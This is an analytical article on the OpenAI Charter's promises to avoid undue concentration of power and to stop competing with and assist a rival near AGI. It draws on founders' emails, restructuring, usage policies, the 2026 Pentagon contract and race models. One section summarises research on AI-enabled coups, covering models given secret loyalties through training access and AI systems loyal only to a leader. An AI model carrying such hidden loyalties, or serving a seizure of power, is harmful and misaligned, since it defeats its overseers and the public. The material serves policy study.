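# The OpenAI Charter's promises on concentration of power and on assisting a rival near AGI

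## The 2018 Charter and the organisation it was written for

The OpenAI Charter is a short statement of principles that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published in April 2018, when it was still a small nonprofit research laboratory. In it, OpenAI explains how it intends to pursue its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine able to do most of the work that people do, benefits everyone. OpenAI made two unusual promises in the Charter. It promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that unduly concentrate power. It also promised that if another developer came close to building AGI first and met certain conditions, it would stop competing with that developer and help it instead. OpenAI has since become a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and a copy of the Charter page saved on 24 June 2026 still contained both promises.

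The name "Charter" can be confusing, because American lawyers also call a corporation's founding certificate its "charter". Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, took the company to trial in 2026 over its shift toward profit, and Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* said OpenAI's "founding charter" required it to open-source technology. The 2018 Charter has no such requirement, and in it OpenAI said it expected to publish less in future.

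### How the text came about

The worry about concentrated power goes back at least to a quarrel among OpenAI's founders in 2017. Late that summer they were discussing a for-profit company that could raise money for computing, and Musk wanted a majority of the shares and control at the start. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation that September. On 20 September two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk and to Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create such a dictatorship, but they objected that the proposed structure would let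 Musk do the same. Musk broke off the talks that day, and OpenAI remained a nonprofit.

Some of the Charter's phrasing appears four months later. On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google. Brockman answered that night with a plan for growth, from about 40 staff at the start of 2017 to 100 at the end of 2018 and 900 two years later. He called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool. He argued that to keep it, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, since "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity" (a legal duty to put another's interests before one's own). It should also make clear that it would not "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race" to AGI. Brockman was writing to a major donor who was close to leaving, and part of his advice concerned how others should perceive OpenAI, so the thinking behind the Charter was strategic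 as well as ethical.

Musk left in late February. By OpenAI's account, he had told his colleagues that their chance of success was zero. On 2 April Altman sent him the full text of the Charter, said that OpenAI planned to release it the following week, and asked for his thoughts. Musk replied "Sounds fine" 51 minutes later. He therefore saw both promises before the public did and raised no objection, though his short reply doesn't show how closely he had read them. The Charter was public by 18 April, when Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, enclosed it with his evidence to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. Clark (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, called it a document "we recently published" and gave it as an example of the public commitments to AI standards that he wanted to become normal for private companies.

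The two promises changed only in punctuation and in how a numeral was written between the draft and the published version. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI replaced "assiduously" with "diligently" and cut one word from its definition of AGI.

The Charter has no byline. In its preface OpenAI credits two years of work on strategy and the comments of "many people internal and external to OpenAI". One of the insiders was Dario Amodei, who worked on safety there and now runs Anthropic, a rival he founded with other former OpenAI staff. The New Yorker obtained more than 200 pages of notes he took at OpenAI, which Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz used in an April 2026 investigation. According to Tech Brew's summary of the article, the notes show that Amodei advocated the pledge to assist a rival, which insiders called "merge and assist". Because these are the private notes of one participant who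 has since become a competitor, they are good evidence that he pressed for the clause but weaker evidence about who wrote it.

### What the Charter contains

OpenAI defines AGI in the Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition judges a system by its economic performance, whether or not it thinks as people do. OpenAI did not specify who would make the comparison or how to count "most" of the work in an economy. It also removed the word "creative" before "work" from the draft. The draft required a system to surpass people only at most economically valuable creative work; the published definition also covers driving, nursing, building and every other kind of valuable labour, which is probably a higher bar. OpenAI has not kept to one wording since. The Substack author enlightenedspectator points to a February 2023 post in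 which Altman described AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", with no reference to work.

Directly after the definition, OpenAI writes that it will try to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but will also count its mission as fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome". The pledge to assist a rival depends on this sentence. Because the mission is that AGI should turn out well for humanity, not that OpenAI should build it, stepping aside for another developer can be a way of carrying out the mission rather than a defeat. Brockman once said "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it", a remark quoted in *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter in which legal scholars, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees opposed a later restructuring.

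The principles follow under four headings.

Under the principle "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI commits to use any influence it gains over AGI's deployment to benefit everyone, and to "avoid enabling uses of AI or AGI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate ...". It says its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. It expects to need substantial resources, and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders.

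**Long-term safety.** OpenAI promises to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to encourage others to adopt that research. It is also concerned that late-stage AGI development could become a race with no time for precautions. For that reason, it says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to AGI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but it gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical trigger.

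**Technical leadership.** OpenAI believes that policy work and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient, and that it must also work at the cutting edge of AI. This is in some tension with the pledge, because OpenAI has to stay near the front of the field to have any influence there while being ready to stop competing when another project is close to building AGI.

**Cooperative orientation.** OpenAI offers to work with other research and policy institutions and to provide public goods. In 2018 that meant publishing most of its research. OpenAI expected that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

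### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit with no shareholders. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI has since published, Altman described the plan to Musk as a Delaware nonprofit whose bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. OpenAI launched publicly that December. *Not for Private Gain* puts total donations to the nonprofit at $130.5 million, and Musk's lawyers put his share at $38 million.

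By the time of the Charter, OpenAI's leaders already doubted that donations would be enough. On 25 March 2018, eight days before Altman sent out the draft, Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis told Musk about a funding plan Altman was considering. Her message, also in *OpenAI Email Archives*, describes four or five large companies investing for a return of at most 50 times their money. The plan is relevant to the Charter's lines about "substantial resources" and conflicts of interest, because the nonprofit issued them while Altman, its chief fundraiser, was already considering how to bring in investors.

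In March 2019, OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" subsidiary, OpenAI LP, with about 100 employees. Investors in the first round could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the new company. Investors and employees signed agreements that put OpenAI LP's obligation to the Charter ahead of their own financial stake. One director, Holden Karnofsky, thought the deal severely undervalued the nonprofit. The New Yorker, quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #16*, cites notes from the time that record him voting against it, while the minutes record an abstention. OpenAI stands by the minutes.

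OpenAI later dropped the cap. In late 2024 it announced $6.6 billion of new funding that would turn into debt unless it restructured into a more conventional company without limits on profit (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Fortune). OpenAI first proposed to move control of the business away from the nonprofit, which *Not for Private Gain* opposed. In the restructuring of October 2025, the nonprofit kept formal control and took the name OpenAI Foundation. The subsidiary became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests.

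The Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft owns 27%, and employees and other investors own the rest. A minority owner can still hold the right to govern, so Gioino conflates ownership with control in writing that the Foundation "ceded 74% control". Even Musk's lawyer told the jury that the Foundation was nominally in charge. How much control it has in practice is open to question, though, because all but one of its directors also sit on the company's board, according to the New Yorker.

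These changes made the promises harder to keep, although the wording stayed the same. In April 2018 OpenAI had no shareholders, and even a year later it described its work as research rather than commercial products. If it had stopped competing then, its staff would have lost a project they cared about. By May 2026 it was valued at $852 billion, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026), and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Stopping now would put a very large amount of other people's money at risk.

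People inside and outside OpenAI have continued to judge the company by the Charter. By 2020 it had acquired "a quasi-religious quality", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020), an article on the journalist Karen Hao's three days in OpenAI's office. *Not for Private Gain* counted the pledge to assist a rival among six safeguards at stake in the restructuring, and listed its fate under the proposed new structure as "unknown". When Altman published new principles in April 2026, heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) opened by comparing them with the Charter. Insiders told the New Yorker, however, that the Charter no longer guides the company's actions.

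### The mission statement in the tax filings

Much of the news coverage in early 2026 concerned the mission statement in OpenAI's tax returns, not the Charter. Tax-exempt American charities must briefly describe their mission on Form 990, the return they file each year with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The programmer Simon Willison collected OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024. Willison (2026) points out in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that these descriptions have some legal weight, because the IRS can use them to judge whether a charity is keeping to its purpose.

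| Tax year | Wording of the mission |
|---|---|
| 2016 | To advance "digital intelligence" for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; to help the world "build safe AI technology"; to share plans and capabilities openly |
| 2018 | Drops the lines about open sharing and a larger community |
| 2020 | Shortens "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | "General-purpose artificial intelligence" replaces "digital intelligence"; OpenAI will now develop safe AI itself |
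| 2022 | Adds "safely": AI "that safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Keeps one sentence: to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

Willison's comparison shows that the word "safely" first appeared in the filing for 2022 and lasted two years, although Gioino writes that it was in every earlier filing. The filings before 2022 did mention "safe AI technology". The 2024 cut removed every mention of safety, along with the phrase about financial return. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who first noticed the change, argues that it will be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety when neither organisation's mission explicitly refers to it. OpenAI, quoted by Gioino, says the words changed "to serve the same goal".

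OpenAI has a point about the wording. The sentence in the 2024 filing is almost exactly the one that opens the Charter, and *Not for Private Gain* quotes the same phrase from OpenAI's articles of incorporation. The change brought the tax form into line with older documents, and the Charter's mission sentence never contained "safely". But in the Charter that sentence is followed by a page of commitments, including those on safety, while the tax form has nothing after it. The edits to the filings did not change the Charter. The principles in the June 2026 copy match, word for word, those that Clark gave to Congress in April 2018.

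## The promise not to enable undue concentration of power

In a single sentence of the Charter, OpenAI commits to use "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for everyone's benefit, and to "avoid enabling" uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The Charter doesn't define any of these phrases, so the promise about power can be strict or lenient depending on how one reads them.

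### The words of the clause

The phrase "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" covers more than building or owning AGI, since a supply contract or a licence to another company's system would also give OpenAI some influence. Grammatically, the full sentence could be a promise to use that influence for two purposes, to spread the benefits and to avoid enabling harmful uses. The power clause would then have no effect until AGI arrived. It is more natural to read the sentence as two separate commitments, because the second half mentions "AI or AGI", and influence over AGI's deployment has little to do with the uses of ordinary AI. On this reading, the power clause has applied since 2018.

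The promise to "avoid enabling" limits only what OpenAI itself contributes. It does not require OpenAI to stop others, such as a competitor's customer, from concentrating power. OpenAI can enable a use by selling access to a model, customising it or licensing it to a partner. TechRadar, in *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*, reported an example from 2023, when OpenAI's policies forbade military use. According to several OpenAI employees, the Pentagon used the company's models anyway through Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft cloud service with different policies. OpenAI had licensed the technology to Microsoft, so it enabled that use in the ordinary sense, whether or not the use concentrated power.

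The meaning of "enabling" is less clear when the customer could buy an equally good model elsewhere, since a refusal by OpenAI would then change little. One reason to still count the sale as enabling is that the clause would otherwise rule out almost nothing in any market with several good suppliers.

The word "unduly" means that OpenAI accepts some concentration of power. Courts and armies hold concentrated power, and a company with a better product usually gains some. OpenAI doesn't say how much is too much. One could consider the amount of power, whether its holder gained it lawfully and answers to voters and judges, or whether other people could take it back. These tests can give different answers. A government that monitors all its citizens under a valid statute acts legally, but it holds a great deal of power that citizens may struggle to take back.

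OpenAI uses "or" to list undue concentration of power separately from harm to humanity, so a use of AI that made everyone richer could still break the promise if it left too few people in charge.

### Whether the clause binds OpenAI itself

On a narrow reading, the clause covers only misuse by others, such as customers, governments and business partners. People normally "enable" someone else, and "uses" describes conduct rather than size or ownership. If OpenAI had wanted to limit its own power, it could have promised to avoid concentrating power. OpenAI also writes in the Charter that it expects to "marshal substantial resources" and must be at the cutting edge of AI, which would be hard to do without becoming powerful.

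Read broadly, the clause also covers the power that OpenAI itself accumulates. The sentence begins with OpenAI's own influence over AGI, and two sentences later OpenAI promises to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders, so the paragraph is partly about insiders. The history also supports this reading, because in 2017 Sutskever and Brockman feared that Musk would gain too much power by controlling OpenAI. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) is similarly broad and rejects AI "whose benefits or control are concentrated in the hands of a few". Altman restated the promise in the 2026 principles, although heise online pointed out that OpenAI has itself become one of the most powerful companies in the industry.

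The wording best supports a position between the two. The clause has no exception for OpenAI's own uses of AI. If executives used an unreleased model to manipulate an election, OpenAI would have enabled a use of AI that concentrates power, and it would be strange if the promise allowed this because the users worked there. But growth in revenue, computing power or market share is not in itself a use of AI, so anyone who wants to bring it under the clause has to rely on the paragraph's purpose more than its words.

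### OpenAI's rules for customers and models

To apply the clause to a particular contract, OpenAI would need a list of forbidden uses, a test for "unduly" and someone with the authority to refuse. Outsiders would also need some record of its decisions. OpenAI came closest to this in July 2026, when it published its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*. One of the four principles is that AI should strengthen democratic institutions and avoid concentration of power. OpenAI's test is mostly about accountability. The company leaves hard decisions about force and privacy to governments that answer to their publics and act within the rule of law. It refuses to support using AI to violate the laws that govern public authority, or to get around elections, audits and other oversight. It plans to apply the principles case by case and build up precedents, as common-law courts do.

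Two other sets of rules apply more generally. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) set out what customers may not do, and the latest version takes effect on 20 November 2026. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) begins with "red-line principles" that apply to all deployments of its models. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to these principles in the December 2025 and August 2026 updates, though both updates included small edits that OpenAI did not list.

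| Subject | Usage policies | Model Spec red lines | National security principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No monitoring or profiling with people's private information without their authorisation; no real-time biometric identification in public | No mass surveillance or persecution | No "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring of a government's own population |
| Civic processes | No political campaigning, lobbying, election interference or "demobilization" | No manipulation; no erosion of participation in civic processes | No circumvention of elections |
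| Seizure of power | No rule by that name | No rule by that name | No evasion of legal limits, oversight or accountability |

OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* explains that the company's ban on campaigning covers only campaign messages produced or distributed at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and that the company permits other civic and campaign work.

The usage policies bind customers, so the ban on lobbying with OpenAI's tools does not restrain OpenAI's own lobbying. OpenAI can also grant exceptions to chosen partners. National security, intelligence and police customers need its approval. OpenAI says even approved customers must follow its rules on mass surveillance and evading oversight. Customers with the most power over other people therefore work under terms they negotiate with OpenAI.

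OpenAI can also rewrite the rules. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) notes that OpenAI removed its explicit bans on military and warfare uses in 2024. The company's changelog has only one entry for that year, which describes an update to make the policies "clearer" and more specific to each service.

Outsiders can check some of this by comparing successive versions of the published rules and by testing public models. *SpecEval* (2025) audits models by comparing a developer's published specification with its model's answers and with the judgments its model gives when acting as an evaluator. OpenAI released its own set of test scenarios in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). It reports broad improvement on these tests but acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow its Model Spec.

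Such tests are better at catching a model that answers forbidden questions than a customer who misuses the answers to permitted ones. A surveillance programme could consist of thousands of routine requests to match names or summarise records, each harmless-looking on its own. To detect it, someone would have to see how the customer used the system over time, and outsiders can't. They also can't see most of the exceptions OpenAI grants. OpenAI says it will share the precedents from its national security decisions "with the company", within legal and security limits, but makes no similar promise to the public. It accepts that even its own view of highly sensitive deployments may be limited.

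### Research on AI-enabled coups

OpenAI did not explain in the Charter how AI might concentrate power. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, describes several ways this could happen. It focuses on future systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. People who want to seize a country today need many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Advanced AI could remove this check by doing much of their work.

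The report identifies three risk factors. First, leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. A head of state with an obedient automated army, for example, would no longer need to persuade officers to follow an illegal order. Second, someone with access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty, which would be hard to detect after a government or army had adopted the model. Third, a few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. Davidson and colleagues consider concentration within the leading AI projects as well as between projects, so a company's executives could hold such an advantage over their own colleagues and over competitors.

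Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report, names the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage such a coup, and says one could happen even in established democracies. In an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, Davidson said that plotters could subvert an existing army, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances.

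All of this is a forecast, and it depends on AI replacing large numbers of people in government and the military before institutions adapt. A more recent forum post, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post Mythos*, describes a nearer possibility. It argues that Anthropic's Mythos model already makes cyberattacks on important infrastructure faster and less dependent on expertise, and that rival and open models will soon catch up. A smaller group could then cause serious disruption at a critical moment. If the post is right about how fast these abilities spread, exclusive access would become less dangerous and small groups of attackers more dangerous. The post supports only part of the coup scenario, because disrupting a government is much easier than replacing it.

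Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers write and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share frontier systems with multiple stakeholders. The recommendation on misuse closely fits the power clause however the clause is interpreted, and OpenAI's usage policies include rules against misuse.

Audits for secret loyalties fit less well, because the likely culprits are insiders, whom the narrow reading would not cover. Yet the report counts the leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to attempt a coup. OpenAI does not promise such audits in its usage policies or its national security principles. The Model Spec offers a partial safeguard, since models should obey its fundamental rules even when a system message from OpenAI conflicts with them. But OpenAI also writes those rules, and it describes the Spec as covering the models that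 power its products, which might not include a powerful model that staff used only inside the company.

The recommendation to share frontier systems goes further than the Charter. OpenAI promised to spread the benefits of AGI widely, but it could do this while keeping sole control of the strongest model. One could derive a duty to share access from the wide reading of the promise, but that would stretch the words "avoid enabling uses".

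### The Pentagon agreement of 2026

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for use on the US military's classified networks. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, wanted companies to permit every lawful use of their models. Anthropic had turned down a similar agreement hours before OpenAI's deal. It wanted explicit bans on the mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons that strike without human oversight. The administration responded that it would label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026).

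The next day, OpenAI announced three red lines in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It ruled out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for making high-stakes automated decisions, as in a "social credit" system. The contract language published with them is weaker. It allows the department to use the models "for all lawful purposes" and bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. It also rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, in line with existing legal authorities.

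OpenAI relies on other safeguards where the contract falls short of the red lines. It runs the models only in the cloud, not on weapons or other devices in the field. It keeps control of its safety systems, including classifiers that screen for forbidden requests, and has security-cleared staff working with the department. It can end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

Critics doubted that the contract would restrain the government. Kahn reports that Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, accused the company of agreeing to "all lawful purposes" and then adding "window dressing". Because Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, had refused to concede these points to Anthropic, observers suspected that he had accepted something weaker from OpenAI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*.

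Government agencies can buy location data from phones or records from fitness apps, and AI could combine this data to track large numbers of people. The law on this is unclear. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, acknowledged that OpenAI could not stop agencies from buying such data, but said the contract made the ban on mass domestic surveillance binding.

Mulligan also argued that the contract held the department to today's laws, so a later change in the law would not loosen the limits. Charles Bullock, a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, agreed that the contract seemed to bind the department to existing interpretations of surveillance law, but he saw nothing in the published text to stop the department from changing its own policy on autonomous weapons. He added that nobody could judge the limits without the full contract, which OpenAI says government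 rules prevent it from publishing.

Altman conceded that the deal was "definitely rushed". He said OpenAI had moved quickly to calm a dispute that might otherwise have led the government to nationalise an AI company or force one to hand over its technology. He also defended the deal on the principle that elected officials answer to voters and executives do not. In remarks that Kahn quotes, he said he was terrified by the prospect of AI companies acting as though they outranked the government. He was equally worried about a government that approved of mass domestic surveillance. His argument is strongest where Congress and the courts control the military, and weaker in the situation the critics had in mind, where officials stretch the law or keep its use secret.

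On 2 March OpenAI announced additional terms that bar intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and apply explicitly to personal data that the department buys. This was a real improvement because it addressed the gap that Mulligan had been asked about days before. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for argument about data on Americans that the department collects incidentally. OpenAI also said the department had "affirmed" that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a new agreement to use its services, but the new contract language it published does not mention the NSA. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's muddled messaging that week had raised further questions about how far it would go for the government.

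In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), OpenAI extended its July principles to this contract and called the earlier restrictions "consistent" with them. The July wording on weapons is looser, though. In February, OpenAI's red line was that its technology would not be used to direct autonomous weapons. The July principles allow some autonomous use of force if people set suitable limits in advance, and OpenAI says a human does not have to approve every action.

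The narrow reading of the power clause required OpenAI to avoid giving the government undue power over other people. OpenAI largely treated lawful power as acceptable when it agreed to "all lawful purposes." This is a reasonable rule in a stable democracy, but it offers little protection against the elected leader in Davidson's example, who uses AI to dismantle the checks that make the law effective. The February terms were hard to reconcile with the clause because they did not clearly cover purchased data. OpenAI has a much better case under the March terms, if the full contract matches its description.

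The surveillance terms also protect only Americans, although OpenAI says in the Charter that its primary duty is to humanity. OpenAI's answer, in the July principles, is that global power could shift toward authoritarian states if they have advanced AI and democracies do not. That is a serious reason to work with the US military, but it would justify almost any sale to the military, so it does not help to decide when a concentration of power becomes undue.

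On the wide reading, OpenAI also had to consider its own position, because it had taken a contract just as the government was trying to exclude a major competitor. In its favour, OpenAI opposed the government's label for Anthropic and asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms. Davidson and colleagues likewise advise governments to buy critical AI systems from several independent providers.

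Firmer limits that let OpenAI veto more of the military's decisions would have left the government with less power to abuse, but they would also have given a private company more power over the government. Goldman thought the underlying problem was that so few executives and officials make these decisions. A law passed by Congress would restrain the military without leaving the decision to OpenAI. In July, OpenAI said it supported legislation on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk military uses.

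## How the pledge to stop competing and assist is meant to work

OpenAI has promised to help a rival that nears AGI first. According to *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Tyler Whitmer, this "Stop and Assist" commitment survived the October 2025 restructuring.

To carry out the pledge, OpenAI would have to notice that a rival was nearing AGI, judge whether the rival qualified, estimate its chance of success, stop competing, and agree on how to help.

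### The five steps

The pledge applies when a project "comes close to building AGI before we do". A "project" could be a company, a government programme or an international laboratory. It must be close to AGI as the Charter defines it, so a rival that merely sells the best model on the market would not count. The words "before we do" could describe either a rival far ahead of OpenAI or one that will probably finish first with OpenAI just behind. Including close finishes fits the pledge's purpose better, because developers have the most reason to hurry when the race is close. OpenAI does not say who should watch competitors for signs of AGI, or how it would learn about work that a rival keeps secret.

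The rival must also be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". The first term could mean that the project shares OpenAI's mission of benefiting everyone, or just that its leaders have good intentions. The second describes an attitude, which a project could show by publishing a policy or by doing something costly, such as delaying a profitable release. If stated intentions were enough, almost every large developer could qualify, while a very strict test of conduct might exclude them all. OpenAI doesn't say who would judge this, so the decision would fall to its own executives and board.

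OpenAI gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years only as an example of a trigger. "Success" could mean building AGI or building it safely. If OpenAI stopped competing whenever a well-founded estimate rose just above 50%, nearly half of the rivals it stopped for would still have no AGI two years later. OpenAI doesn't say what would happen after a wrong forecast, including whether it could start competing again.

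OpenAI's promise to stop competing covers only "this project", so in theory the company could keep competing with everyone else. But it sells the same models in competition with all its rivals, so it would have to decide how much of that business to give up. "Assisting" is equally open to interpretation and could mean any of the measures below.

| Possible measure | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| **Stop:** halt the largest training runs | OpenAI gives up its chance of building AGI first but can keep selling existing models |
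| **Stop:** hold back new models | The rival faces less commercial pressure, but may suspect that OpenAI is still training in private |
| **Stop:** leave the market | Competition for customers ends, and so does OpenAI's income |
| **Assist:** share safety research | Costs little and is useful even if the rival never builds AGI |
| **Assist:** test the rival's models | Gives the rival a second opinion, if it grants access to unreleased systems |
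| **Assist:** lend computing power | Speeds up the rival, unless the agreement reserves the computers for safety work |
| **Assist:** move staff | Passes on know-how and is hard to reverse |
| **Assist:** merge | Ends the separate project altogether |

In Altman's February 2023 post, OpenAI described the clause as being about "assisting other organizations to advance safety" instead of racing with them, which is narrower than the Charter's wording. OpenAI could satisfy this description by sharing research and testing models, while refusing to help build the AGI itself.

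OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could assist a rival only with the rival's consent. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) infers this requirement from the Charter's phrase "case-by-case agreements". The two sides would therefore negotiate the terms late in the race, when time was short. Competition law and OpenAI's contract with Microsoft could also impede a merger. The same paper describes a modest form of assistance from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. They tested only publicly released models, but a project close to AGI would need help with unreleased ones.

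### Why a close race is dangerous

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written by three OpenAI researchers a year after the Charter (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield 2019), examines the economics behind the Charter's concern about a late-stage race. The researchers point out that careful development takes time and money for testing, studying social effects and sometimes delaying or abandoning a product. If the first company to market gains a lasting advantage, each company has a reason to spend less on care, even if all of them would prefer a safer industry. The researchers acknowledge that the first company may gain no such advantage, since latecomers can learn from its research and mistakes. They also note that AI development may be a continuing contest to stay ahead, with no finishing line. The pledge fits such a contest poorly, because it presupposes a finishing line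 that one project is about to reach.

A race can also harm safety work that does not belong to any one company. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which is mainly about the United States and China, argues that racing would leave less time and fewer resources for research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Racing would also encourage secrecy and make joint safety research harder.

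There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step. An Unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

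The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Participants' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In a further, unplanned analysis of 338 participants, people chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. The first effect was robust, but the second was weaker and depended on what the players had done in the previous round.

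Participants risked only their own payoffs, not a disaster for everyone, so the experiment is a loose guide to AI laboratories. If the pattern carries over, laboratories will be most tempted to take risks when a rival is ahead and about to win, which is when OpenAI promised to stop competing.

### The "Racing to the precipice" model

The standard formal treatment of this problem, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), predates OpenAI. It models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains capability as how quickly a developer could build the technology without precautions. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and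 the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team does not mind who wins if *e* = 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1. When *µ* is large, skill decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

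Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a tiny *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams, because the team adds a risk of disaster in cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The probability of disaster is then 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero once *µ* reaches *en*. With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, the risk is 80% for five teams, 67% for three and 50% for two.

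If every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level *s* depends on the capability gap *Δ* between it and the second team. To overtake, the second team would have to reduce its own safety to *s* − *Δ*, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). The two payoffs are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it (up to the maximum of 1).

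This result is the clearest argument for the assist pledge. Suppose enmity is 1 and three teams have capabilities of 1.6, 1.5 and 0.9 (invented figures). The leader is only 0.1 ahead, so its safety level is 0.1 and the risk of disaster is 90%. If the second team withdraws, the gap grows to 0.7 and the risk falls to 30%. But if the third team's capability is 1.45, the withdrawal increases the gap only to 0.15, and the risk is still 85%. In this model, a team's withdrawal reduces the risk most when that team is the leader's only close rival.

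The model also supports the second half of the pledge, to assist the rival. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge is the most helpful way to reduce their number. They found that having fewer teams is safer except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against a large field.

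Lower enmity can matter even more than fewer teams. With two teams, no information and *µ* = 1, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 50% to zero. OpenAI in effect claims low enmity when it says that helping another developer succeed would fulfil its mission. Acting on that attitude throughout the race might improve safety more than withdrawing near the end. The model doesn't show whether this is true, because its teams choose their safety level only once.

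The model's result on information is more awkward for the pledge, because disaster is least likely when nobody knows how capable anyone is, yet OpenAI has to know how close a rival is before it can stop competing with it. In a newer model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), openness by contrast makes restraint easier. Two profit-seeking firms can change their speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the risk of disaster rises as the more advanced firm gets further ahead of that research. If firms can hide their latest systems for a while, mutual restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This model fits the pledge better, because the pledge requires OpenAI to respond to a rival's progress.

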